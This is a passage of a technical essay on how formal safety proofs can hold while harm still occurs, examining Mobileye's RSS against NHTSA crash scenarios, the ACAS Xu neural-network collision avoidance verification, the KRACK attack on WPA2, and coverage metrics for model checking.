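The catalogue comes from Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa's *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (2007). They used a 2004 database of police-reported crashes, which represents about 5.9 million crashes involving at least one car, van, pickup or similar vehicle. They sorted these by how the vehicles were moving and what went wrong just before the crash. This gave 36 named scenarios, which cover 99.4% of the crashes, and a 37th called "other". They also estimated the functional years lost in each scenario, meaning years of life lost to deaths and years of capacity lost to injuries.

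Mobileye illustrates 14 scenarios and works out who is to blame in each. These correspond to 15 of NHTSA's scenarios because one illustration covers both pedestrians and cyclists. Mobileye excludes scenarios that do not arise from interactions between road users, such as vehicle failure, loss of control and crashes with stationary objects. The mapping and totals below are our own, not published by Mobileye or NHTSA.

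| Group | NHTSA scenarios | Responsible under RSS | Crashes | Functional years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way traffic | Lead vehicle stopped; decelerating; moving at lower constant speed; accelerating | The following car | 27.46% | 15.27% |
| Cut-ins and drifting | Changing lanes; turning; drifting (all with vehicles travelling in the same direction) | The car that cut in too close or drifted | 11.07% | 5.57% |
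| Two-way traffic | Vehicles travelling in opposite directions, with and without a manoeuvre | The car that left its lane, or sometimes both | 2.34% | 8.58% |
| Junctions | Running a red light; running a stop sign; straight crossing paths without signals; left turn across an oncoming vehicle's path without signals | Usually the car without priority, but the other car if it had room to stop | 12.71% | 16.27% |
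| Pedestrians and cyclists | Pedestrian crash and cyclist crash, both without a prior manoeuvre | The car, unless it meets conditions on speed and braking | 1.07% | 6.63% |
| **Walked through** | **15 scenarios** | | **54.65%** | **52.32%** |
| **Set aside** | Control loss with and without a prior action; road departure with a manoeuvre, without one and while backing up; vehicle failure; object crash with and without a manoeuvre (8 scenarios) | No answer | **20.64%** | **31.93%** |
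| **Neither** | Turning at junctions without signals; left turn across an oncoming vehicle's path at signals; right turn at signals; backing into a vehicle; parking; following vehicle making a manoeuvre; evasive action with and without a manoeuvre; animal crash with and without a manoeuvre; pedestrian crash and cyclist crash with a manoeuvre; non-collision incident; other (14 scenarios) | No answer | **24.73%** | **15.74%** |

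The three groups contain all 37 scenarios, and their shares add up to 100% apart from rounding. Two of the matches are uncertain. Mobileye labels one picture as a left turn "against crossing traffic", but its text describes a left turn in front of an oncoming car. The table follows the text. Mobileye also counts animals as vulnerable road users, although it discusses only pedestrians in that group. If we followed the label instead and added animal crashes without a prior manoeuvre, the share of crashes walked through would rise from 55% to 64%, and the share of years lost from 52% to 54%.

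The document does not establish Mobileye's conclusion that RSS covers all the scenarios in the catalogue that involve several road users. For example, Mobileye never discusses left turns at traffic lights, which account for 121,000 functional years lost. The rules on priority at junctions would probably give a clear answer for these turns, but it is less obvious how they would apply to a driver who swerves around an obstacle and hits somebody else. An auditor should record all 14 of these scenarios as unchecked.

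The scenarios that Mobileye set aside accounted for 21% of the crashes but 32% of the functional years lost. They include the worst scenario in the catalogue, in which a driver going straight along a country road in bad weather typically skids on the wet surface and runs off the road. It accounted for 478,000 of the functional years lost, twice as many as running into a stopped vehicle, which was nearly twice as common.

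A rule about keeping clear of other road users can reasonably leave out a car that slides into a ditch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they are concerned with the decisions of a car whose hardware and software work correctly, and that other standards deal with failures. But this scenario does not fall as clearly outside the rule as Mobileye suggests, because about 58,000 of its 529,000 crashes involved at least one other vehicle. A rule about safe distance might have been relevant in those crashes. To cover the rest, engineers would need a different property, such as a limit on speed based on tyre grip.

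### Does the audit test blame or prevention?

The audit starts from collisions that have already happened. In the first group, for example, Mobileye assumes that a car has run into the one ahead and concludes that the rear driver is to blame for not responding properly. Mobileye's stated goal is to show that when a driver's response counts as proper under RSS, a person judging the same case would agree. The audit therefore tests whether blame under RSS matches human judgment, whereas a coverage audit would test whether the collision could happen while the car obeys RSS.

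The two questions have different answers because the self-driving car could be either vehicle in a crash. Running into a stopped vehicle is the most common scenario in the catalogue, with 16% of all crashes. If the self-driving car is behind, the verdict is "excluded", since a car that obeys RSS would have stopped in time. If it is in front, the verdict is "permitted", because a distracted human can still run into it even though it obeyed every rule. NHTSA's typology has one row for both cases, so an auditor would need to split it.

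Mobileye did not do this, so the 55% is only the share of crashes that Mobileye discussed, not the share that RSS would prevent. An auditor could avoid the "permitted" verdicts by assuming that everyone else obeys RSS too, but that would change them to "assumed away" and would not help anyone on a road with human drivers.

If a car can avoid a collision by braking or swerving without breaking the rules towards anybody else, RSS requires it to do so, even when another driver is at fault. This should prevent some crashes that the car did not cause. It is not a guarantee, because there may be no such manoeuvre, and the car plans its escape assuming that the other driver will carry on as before.

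Even as a test of blame, the audit is fairly weak. Mobileye compares RSS's answers with its own view of common sense, and does not report a survey, court rulings or the findings of crash investigators. It also describes a case in which RSS and common sense disagree. If a car without priority pulls out in front of another car that has enough room to stop but doesn't, the car with priority can be solely responsible under RSS. Mobileye accepts that people would often put some of the blame on the driver who pulled out.

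Mobileye replies that RSS will never clear a self-driving car that people would blame. This is true when the self-driving car has priority, because RSS then holds it to a stricter standard than people would. But when the self-driving car pulls out, RSS can clear it completely even though people would hold it partly responsible. This case appears to be a counterexample to the claim that the audit was meant to support.

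### The child behind the parked car

The most common pedestrian scenario makes up only 0.66% of the crashes in the catalogue but 5.2% of the functional years lost. It averages about 3.7 years lost per crash, compared with a quarter of a year when a car runs into a stopped vehicle. Najm and colleagues found that the pedestrian was running into the road in 36% of these cases. An auditor who ranked scenarios by frequency might spend little time on this scenario.

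Mobileye considers a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The self-driving car's camera may not see the child until the car is within 0.3 metres of the child, measured along the road. Even at 1 metre per second, the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. To be sure of never hitting a child like this, it would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than walking pace, which Mobileye calls "too defensive".

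It therefore gives up on guaranteeing that there will be no collision, and defines who is responsible for one. The car is not at fault if it meets these conditions:

- It was not driving unreasonably fast, given the speed limit and the road.
- Once the child became visible, it did not accelerate during its response time, and it then braked until it stopped or the collision happened.
- Its average speed between the child's appearance and the collision was lower than the child's.

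Under the rule, if a car rolls past at 9 km/h, brakes as required and hits a child running at 10 km/h, the child is at fault. The verdict is "permitted" because the car can satisfy the rule and still hit the child. Mobileye argues that this outcome is acceptable because the car will be moving either very slowly or much more slowly than the pedestrian. The first part is somewhat reassuring, since slow impacts tend to do less damage. The second is an argument about fairness, and it is not clear why a child's running speed should determine how fast a car may acceptably hit them.

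In the original paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle the same problem differently. They require a car to allow for people it cannot see, except where that would mean planning for an "unreasonable" situation, and they let it assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it. An auditor using this version would mark the scenario "assumed away", even though the street, the car and the child are the same. The auditor therefore needs to know which document the engineers implemented.

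A similar collision happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Under Mobileye's rule, the answer would depend partly on what counts as an unreasonable speed near a school at that time of day. RSS does not specify that speed, so someone else has to choose it.

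### Is it fair to ask for more?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer the objection that RSS permits collisions with the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against ever being surrounded would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Hasuo agrees that a world without accidents is unrealistic, because other drivers may break the rules.

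This is a good reply for the car on the highway. As with the water plant whose pump never runs, a property that rules out every collision would also rule out driving. But it does not settle the case of the hidden child, because the car on the residential street could prevent that crash by going slower, while the surrounded car cannot prevent its crash. Mobileye rejects going slower there because it would make driving too slow. That may be the right decision, but it depends on a judgment about how much delay is worth accepting to protect children, which cannot be settled by proof.

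The same trade-off appears in the distance formula. If the front car in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that kept the required 56.5 metres is 5 metres too close. Engineers could raise b_max to be safe, but allowing for a front car that stops instantly increases the required distance to 81.5 metres, and traffic would not flow normally at those distances. A quicker response shortens the required distance. With the 0.3 seconds that Hasuo gives as an example, and the other values from the earlier example, 34 metres is enough.

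Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined these numbers in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They objected that a car's braking depends on slopes, bends, tyres and the road surface, which vary along a journey and may be unknown to the following car. If the following car assumes the worst about everything, it has to leave impractically long gaps. They suggested dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges and choosing suitable values for each.

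If the front car is on dry road but the rear car is on a wet patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s², the safe distance rises to 117 metres, about twice the original figure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, and they want regulators to set them. The harder problem is for a car to know which values apply before it reaches the wet patch. If the car gets this wrong, the theorem is still true, but its assumptions don't match the road conditions.

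### Crashes that human drivers do not have

The crashes in NHTSA's catalogue all date from 2004 and involved human drivers, whose mistakes determine how common each scenario is. Drivers who speed, drink or fall asleep contribute to many of the road departures, so the percentages could be very different for a fleet of robotaxis. The catalogue also lacks new types of crash, which is a bigger problem.

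On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, which is sensible after a minor crash because it clears the road. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

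NHTSA's typology sorts crashes by what happened immediately before the impact, so it has no category for the second half of this event, which would probably be recorded as a pedestrian crash. Human drivers do sometimes drag people, but a driver who has just hit someone will usually realise that the person might be under the car. Nobody compiling human crashes in 2004 had a reason to ask whether a routine for pulling over could start at the wrong moment.

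RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off while it is in a dangerous situation, and a person under the car is about as close as possible. But the rule can cover this scenario only if the software knows that she is there. An auditor would have to write down and check the assumption that the car keeps track of everyone it has hit, which there would be little reason to do without this scenario in the catalogue.

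Waymo's recent recalls include more examples of situations that a list of human crashes leaves out. The recalls concern Waymo's software, so they aren't evidence of how well RSS works.

The first involves no crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns software that could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no resulting collisions. Drivers have to stop for these buses because children may be about to cross, so passing one is dangerous even if the road looks clear. A catalogue of crashes cannot include the times when no child was there. If a vehicle had hit a child, the typology would have recorded a pedestrian crash but not the bus.

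Another recall, of 3,791 vehicles, followed an incident on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In its recall letter, NHTSA (2026) explained that the software might slow the car and then drive into standing water. People drive into floods too, but none of the 37 scenarios involves flooding. The verdict for RSS would be "not expressible", because its rules describe roads and road users and have no variable for water depth.

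The rules of the road can also change temporarily. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. RSS gives one route priority over another according to things like traffic lights. If the model can't represent an officer overruling a green light, a car could drive through the officer's signal and still comply with RSS, as long as it kept a safe distance from everyone. The engineers would have to add the officer's signals to the model and let them change the priority.

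The other recall that day was for driving into closed freeway lanes. RSS permits a car to enter an empty closed lane because there is nobody in it to keep a safe distance from. Workers may be further along, and the car could be travelling at high speed by the time it detects them. RSS would then require it to respond, but the lane is closed so that drivers never have to rely on braking in time.

Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because, according to NHTSA (2026), they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving. Some had driven past signs marking the ramp as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. An auditor could then have added "the car enters a closed freeway" to the catalogue, and might have ticked it off once Waymo dealt with the recall.

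That would have been premature. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company filed the new recall on 19 November. The entry "closed freeway", like "loss of control", covers more than one scenario. A car that recognises a closed ramp marked by a sign may still miss a single coned-off lane on an open freeway.

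## How can a property be proved and the harm still happen?

A proof about one component can be correct while the harm comes from how that component interacts with everything around it. This happened with neural networks meant to keep aircraft apart and with the encryption that protects Wi-Fi. In both cases, researchers later widened the formal model and reached a different conclusion about the harm.

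### A property of a single output

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The choice depends on the position and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

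The designers calculated the best advisories in advance and stored them in tables. The tables take up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers, according to Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Researchers therefore proposed replacing them with 45 small neural networks, which need about 3 megabytes.

The networks only approximate the tables, so they might give a bad advisory where the tables gave a good one. In 2017 Katz and co-authors presented Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about neural networks, and applied it to these networks. One property they checked was that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn.

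This property concerns only one output of one network at one moment. Whether the aircraft collides with the intruder also depends on how far the aircraft turns in the next second, where the intruder is by then, and what the networks command next.

Clavière and colleagues explain why it is hard to do better at the level of the network. Aviation engineers normally break down a requirement on the whole system into a complete specification for each component. For a neural network, they usually have only a set of examples, which give the right answer only at particular points. Researchers can add local properties, each pairing a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output, but even together these do not necessarily guarantee that the aircraft never collide.

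### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks keep aircraft far enough apart to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, a near mid-air collision is a hazard rather than a loss, since two aircraft 400 feet apart may still miss each other.

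The analysis uses favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Their method, backward reachability, starts from the bad outcome and looks for a way to get there:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small cells, each with a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
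2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force during that second.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard any in which they would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they are outside the system's range, and the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

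It would be impossible to run the networks on every earlier state if the inputs could take any value. Bak and Tran therefore quantized the system by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so each step involves only a finite number of inputs.

The disadvantage is that the results apply only to the rounded version, so even a successful proof would not show that the original networks are safe. Whenever the search found a near collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded version is safe or with a near collision in the original.

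### The encounter that the system caused

The search found near collisions within about a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one, an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slower aircraft could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

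In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approached a slower aircraft from behind. By our calculation from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the two would have passed safely, about 4,300 feet apart, if neither had turned. Instead, the networks commanded right turns for almost a minute and brought the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path. The two ended up 254 feet apart.

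The rule about an intruder directly ahead did not help, because the intruder was behind or to the side at every step. This encounter can receive any of the four verdicts, depending on what engineers model, assume and prove.

| Model and assumptions | Property | Verdict on the encounter | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output of one network | Turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | Not expressible | Yes |
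| The whole flight, in one-second steps | Turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | Permitted | Yes |
| The whole flight, in one-second steps | No near collision | Excluded | No |
| The whole flight, with an own speed of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | No near collision | Assumed away | Yes, for the rounded version |

"Not expressible" applies to the single network because a harm scenario is a course of events, and a model of one network doesn't connect an advisory to the positions of the aircraft a second later. Distance is one of the network's inputs, so an auditor could write down "the aircraft are 254 feet apart", but that describes only one moment.

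The failed proof is the most useful result in the table because the property is the right one and engineers learn that they have to change the system. Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so to get a successful proof, Bak and Tran had to require the aircraft that carries the system to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, far faster than most drones fly.

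Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft with the system and 185 for the intruder. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second for the aircraft with the system, they found a near collision at 964. The final distance was 498.5 feet, just inside the limit for a near collision.

Even the successful proofs don't cover every moment, because Bak and Tran check for near collisions only once a second. If one aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second and the other approaches head-on at 1,200, they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. A near collision that begins and ends between two checks is "permitted". Bak and Tran say known methods could extend their analysis to continuous time. Clavière and colleagues' method already covers every instant, although in their example both speeds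 are fixed and the aircraft start only 8,000 feet apart.

### Would simulation have found the same cases?

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for level flight, and another 100 for encounters in which the vertical separation was changing. The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 near collisions, or about one in 88,000 simulations. The others averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so a single batch of these would have about a 93% chance of containing no near collisions.

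More runs might not have shown the full range of dangerous encounters. In 150 million level-flight simulations, every near collision involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second (about 1,020 km/h). The backward search found a near collision in which the intruder flew at 390 feet per second (about 430 km/h) and the aircraft with the system flew at about 120 km/h. These speeds are much more ordinary than those in the encounter from behind, in which the intruder flew at about 1,200 km/h.

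In the slower case, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle the networks received jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

The simulation rates do not measure how often near collisions would happen in real airspace, because Bak and Tran made every speed and direction in the operating range equally likely. Earlier researchers had simulated more realistic encounters, including sensor errors, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. They could not tell whether the sensor errors or the networks caused the near collisions. Designers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them. A system can do well on this measure and still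 cause some near collisions, as in the encounter from behind.

All these failures are from an early prototype of the network version. They are not evidence that the table-based system, or any aircraft in service, fails in the same way.

### Intruders that turn

Assuming that intruders fly straight makes a proof much weaker, because the proof doesn't cover near collisions caused by an intruder's own turn. A near collision found as a counterexample under this assumption is still a problem when intruders can turn, since an intruder might really fly straight.

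Researchers have since relaxed this assumption for ACAS X, the related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats an encounter as a game between two aircraft that make independent decisions. The intruder's pilot may make things worse, even if only out of confusion. The paper proves that, under specified conditions, the other aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision.

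Cleaveland and colleagues still assume a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. Their result concerns safe regions, which are sets of positions and velocities in which no near collision can occur. They did not verify the ACAS X tables directly, since that would involve at least half a trillion cases, so engineers would still have to check that each advisory keeps the aircraft inside a safe region.

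### Two sound proofs about Wi-Fi

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. In this four-way handshake, the two devices use a secret they already share, such as the Wi-Fi password, to derive a fresh key. They encrypt each later message with this key and a number that increases by one every time.

The number must never repeat while the key stays the same. The key and the number n produce a stream of bits s(n), and the sender combines this with a message m to get m ⊕ s(n), where ⊕ means flipping each bit of m that lines up with a 1 in s(n). If the sender uses n for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions:

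(m₁ ⊕ s(n)) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s(n)) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The stream cancels out, so anybody who can guess part of one message learns the same part of the other.

In 2005, Changhua He and four co-authors proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as no number repeats. In 2017, however, Vanhoef and Piessens revealed the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which could let someone in range of a network decrypt traffic.

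The attack depends on the difference between deriving a key and installing it. A phone that has derived the key cannot encrypt with it until it installs it, and installation also sets the number to zero. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point resends the handshake's third message if it does not receive a confirmation. Under the standard, a phone that received this message again would reinstall the same key and reset the number to zero, so its next messages would reuse old numbers. Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make this happen.

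None of this contradicts the proofs. Let K mean that the key stays secret, N that no number repeats, and C that outsiders cannot read the traffic. The two sets of results were

K and (K ∧ N) ⇒ C.

We cannot derive C from these, because nobody had proved N. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, concludes that people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely but apparently not the connection between them. It partly blames the IEEE, the body that publishes the standard, for not describing the handshake's states formally, which left programmers to work from pseudocode scattered through the document. Researchers could not get the standard for free until six months after its publication, by which time manufacturers might already have built it into their hardware.

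For the encryption proofs, the verdict on key reinstallation is "assumed away", since they take it for granted that numbers never repeat. The handshake proof is less straightforward. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three omissions in it, each of which would have been enough to hide KRACK:

- The model did not include the properties of the encryption that uses the key.
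- It had a counter for the group key, which protects messages sent to every device on the network, but no other counters.
- It treated the handshake as a straight line of steps, so a device could never return to an earlier step and reset its counter.

The model has no counter for an individual phone's messages, so an auditor cannot describe a repeated number, and the verdict is "not expressible". Adding the counter would only have changed the verdict to "assumed away", because the auditor could then have described the scenario, but no history in a straight-line model would contain it. The group key's counter already had this problem, because the 2005 proof relied on that counter always increasing, which was not true of every device that followed the standard.

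### Did devices break the rules, or were the rules too weak?

The standard also lists security properties that the handshake must have. When somebody finds an attack, either the devices have violated one of these properties or the properties are inadequate. To test which was true for several known attacks, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties*, modelled them in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples about security protocols, and checked whether each attack violated any of the properties.

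Singh and colleagues modelled devices vulnerable to KRACK and found that the models satisfied every property in the standard. The verdict for KRACK is therefore "permitted", and manufacturers could not have prevented the attack just by meeting the standard. The researchers proposed an additional property, showed that vulnerable devices violate it, and found that enforcing it stops the attack. Adding that property to the standard changes the verdict to "excluded".

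This is almost the same kind of coverage audit as the one at the water plant, with a list of published attacks as the catalogue. Unlike measures of how much a list of properties constrains a design, it can only reveal gaps that a known attack exploits.

### Modelling the missing step

Cremers and colleagues instead kept a familiar property, that an installed key stays secret, and changed the model so that reusing a number would violate it. In their model, an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and number immediately learns the key. This assumption is harsher than reality, where reuse may reveal only some messages. Like the worst-case clause in the definition of a hazard, it means the auditor does not have to work out how much damage each case of reuse would cause.

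Cremers and colleagues also included the parts of the protocol that the 2005 model had left out. In their model, devices can resend messages, install keys repeatedly and run any number of sessions at once. Devices can also enter a sleep mode, in which they save power by ignoring some traffic and receive the current group key again when they wake. The attacker controls the whole network and may already know the secrets that other devices share with the access point. The researchers modelled these mechanisms together because they share keys and counters, which makes it hard to prove properties of each one separately.

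With the fixes removed, Tamarin found the KRACK attacks. This is a useful check, because a model that ruled out a known attack even without the fixes would offer little reassurance about them. Cremers and colleagues then added two rules that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. A device must not reset the number for an installed key, and it must delete the group key before it goes to sleep. With both rules in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the two sides of a handshake agree on who they are talking to and which key they share.

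A formal proof was needed because earlier fixes had rested on informal arguments. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the KRACK attack that bypassed both the fixes they had first suggested and the different one the IEEE had adopted. As with Waymo's closed freeways, people could easily have marked "key reinstallation" as resolved after the first repair.

The proof has around 70 intermediate results, and Tamarin needed some human guidance for three of them. The analysis takes about two hours on eight processor cores. Nearly all of that time goes into showing that the phone and the access point do not reuse numbers when they encrypt messages, a property the 2005 proof left out.

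### What the new proof leaves open

Cremers and colleagues analysed the standard, not the products. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw called Kr00k, which made them continue to encrypt and send messages after a device had been disconnected from the network. The standard does not allow this, and the analysis assumes that devices follow the standard, so the scenario is "assumed away". Android 6 had a different fault that made KRACK much worse. It installed an all-zero key when it received the third handshake message again.

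The model also assumes that a single session never runs the four-way handshake and the exchange for updating the group key at the same time. Cremers and colleagues believe the standard requires this, but a programmer might read it differently. Side channels, such as leaks through a device's timing or power use, are "not expressible" because the model has no variables for them.

Even with the fixes for KRACK, an attacker who has recorded a handshake can still test guesses at the Wi-Fi password without contacting the network again. The property is that an installed key stays secret if nobody has revealed the shared secret from which the devices derived it. If an attacker learns that secret by guessing the password and then reads the traffic, the condition is not met, so the property still holds and the verdict is "permitted".

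If a device reinstalls a group key, an attacker may be able to make it accept old group messages again. The rule about deleting the group key before sleep is meant to prevent this, but Cremers and colleagues neither proved that it always does nor found a case in which it fails. Such a replay would not violate any of the properties they proved, so this scenario is also "permitted".

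## Can software measure whether a list of properties is complete?

Singh and colleagues found a gap in the Wi-Fi standard because they could work from known attacks. Chip designers have long wanted software that finds such gaps without a list of attacks. They use model checkers, programs that search every state of a model for a violation of a property. If there is no violation, most model checkers report only success. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue that engineers should remain suspicious even then, because people write the properties by hand. The designer often writes them, and so has probably overlooked any behaviour they omit.

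### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose the engineers at the water plant add operators' commands to their model and prove that "whenever an operator orders the pump to stop, it stops within ten seconds". If they forgot to let the operators in the model issue that order, the proof succeeds whatever the pump does. The property then holds vacuously, meaning that the situation it applies to never arises in the model.

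To detect this, software replaces "it stops within ten seconds" with a statement that is always false and runs the check again. The new property can hold only if nobody ever orders a stop, so if it passes, the original property passed vacuously, without testing whether the system stops in time. Beer and co-authors at IBM developed an efficient version of this test. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that about 20% of properties passed vacuously when IBM first verified a new hardware design.

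According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but nothing equivalent exists for most of the checks that developers put around AI agents. For example, a developer might accept an agent's work if "every test passes", which is also true when there are no tests.

A property can pass a vacuity check and still be far too weak. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide to a tool for verifying blockchain programs, describes the check as useful but "not a good measure for coverage". The 4 mg/L limit isn't vacuous, because a faulty controller could violate it, but it doesn't protect against pathogens.

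### Breaking the system on purpose

Software testers often measure coverage by counting the parts of a program that their tests reach. This doesn't help with a model checker, which visits every state anyway. In 1999, Hoskote and co-authors proposed changing one part of the system and checking whether the property then fails. If the property still holds, that part is uncovered. Researchers call this measure mutation coverage and the altered systems mutants.

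Chockler and colleagues add that engineers should alter only what the system controls. At the plant, they could make the controller run the pump at the wrong speed, but they shouldn't treat a change in the town's demand for water as a fault.

Suppose a correct controller keeps the chlorine near 2.5 mg/L, and an auditor writes five faulty versions. The engineers start with only the upper limit of 4 mg/L. They then add a lower limit of 0.2 mg/L, and finally a rule that a manual stop shuts off the pump.

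| Faulty controller | Chlorine in the water | Upper limit | Both limits | Both limits and stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses double | 5 mg/L | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Never doses | 0 mg/L | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Doses too late | Falls to 0.1 mg/L before each dose | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Swings | Between 0 and 5 mg/L | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ignores a manual stop | Near 2.5 mg/L | Missed | Missed | Caught |
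| **Score** | | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

Once the auditor sees that a controller can pass without ever dosing, adding the lower limit is an obvious fix. The last controller is harder to catch. Suppose a worker presses the stop button because chlorine is leaking into the pump room, and the pump keeps running. The drinking water is fine, so no limit on its chlorine content would rule out this controller. The engineers have to add a variable for the stop button before they can write a rule that pressing it must stop the pump.

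The new rule also conflicts with the lower chlorine limit, because if a correct controller obeys the button, the chlorine in the water eventually falls below 0.2 mg/L. The engineers would have to make an exception for manual stops and protect residents in some other way, such as closing the outlet. The score of five out of five doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts only faulty controllers.

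A good list of properties can still leave parts of a system uncovered. Suppose two pumps run together, and either could keep the chlorine above 0.2 mg/L alone. Disabling either one alone breaks no property, so both count as uncovered, although the plant needs at least one of them. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes this flaw and proposes also counting a part as covered if disabling it would break a property after some other change, such as disabling the other pump.

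Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues show in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that the result can also depend on whether a fault happens once or every time. If the property is "the alarm sounds at some point", a mutant that skips one alarm passes and a mutant that skips them all fails. If the property is "the sensor's calibration never changes", a mutant whose sensor is always wrong by the same amount passes, but one whose calibration shifts once fails.

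### Looking for what the list leaves open

Claessen (2007), in *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists*, describes a method for finding "forgotten cases", in which the properties leave an output unconstrained at some moment. The method does not require anyone to choose faults. As Große, Kühne and Drechsler explain in *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, software searches for two histories that both satisfy every property but differ in one output at exactly one moment. If such a pair exists, the properties do not determine that output.

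If the list contains only the upper limit on chlorine, the software might find two records of the chlorine level that match except at noon, when one has 2.5 mg/L and the other has 0. Both comply, so an engineer could see that no property on the list requires the plant to disinfect the water. The method needs only the list of properties, so the engineers could use it before they design the controller.

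However, the software would also report the difference between 2.5 and 2.6 mg/L, which doesn't matter. Claessen therefore lets engineers mark the cases they meant to leave open. This makes the results manageable, but an engineer could mark a dangerous case by mistake.

Große and colleagues developed a related method that does use the design, and they tried it on a small processor. They had already proved all their properties, but the method found gaps in four of the seven modules. They reached 100% coverage by adding three properties and excluding some cases they considered harmless. In one of these cases, the processor reaches the last address in its program memory and starts again from zero. The processor's specification makes programmers responsible for avoiding this. Under our verdicts, the exclusion changed the case from "permitted" to "assumed away", and the gap was counted as closed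 in the score.

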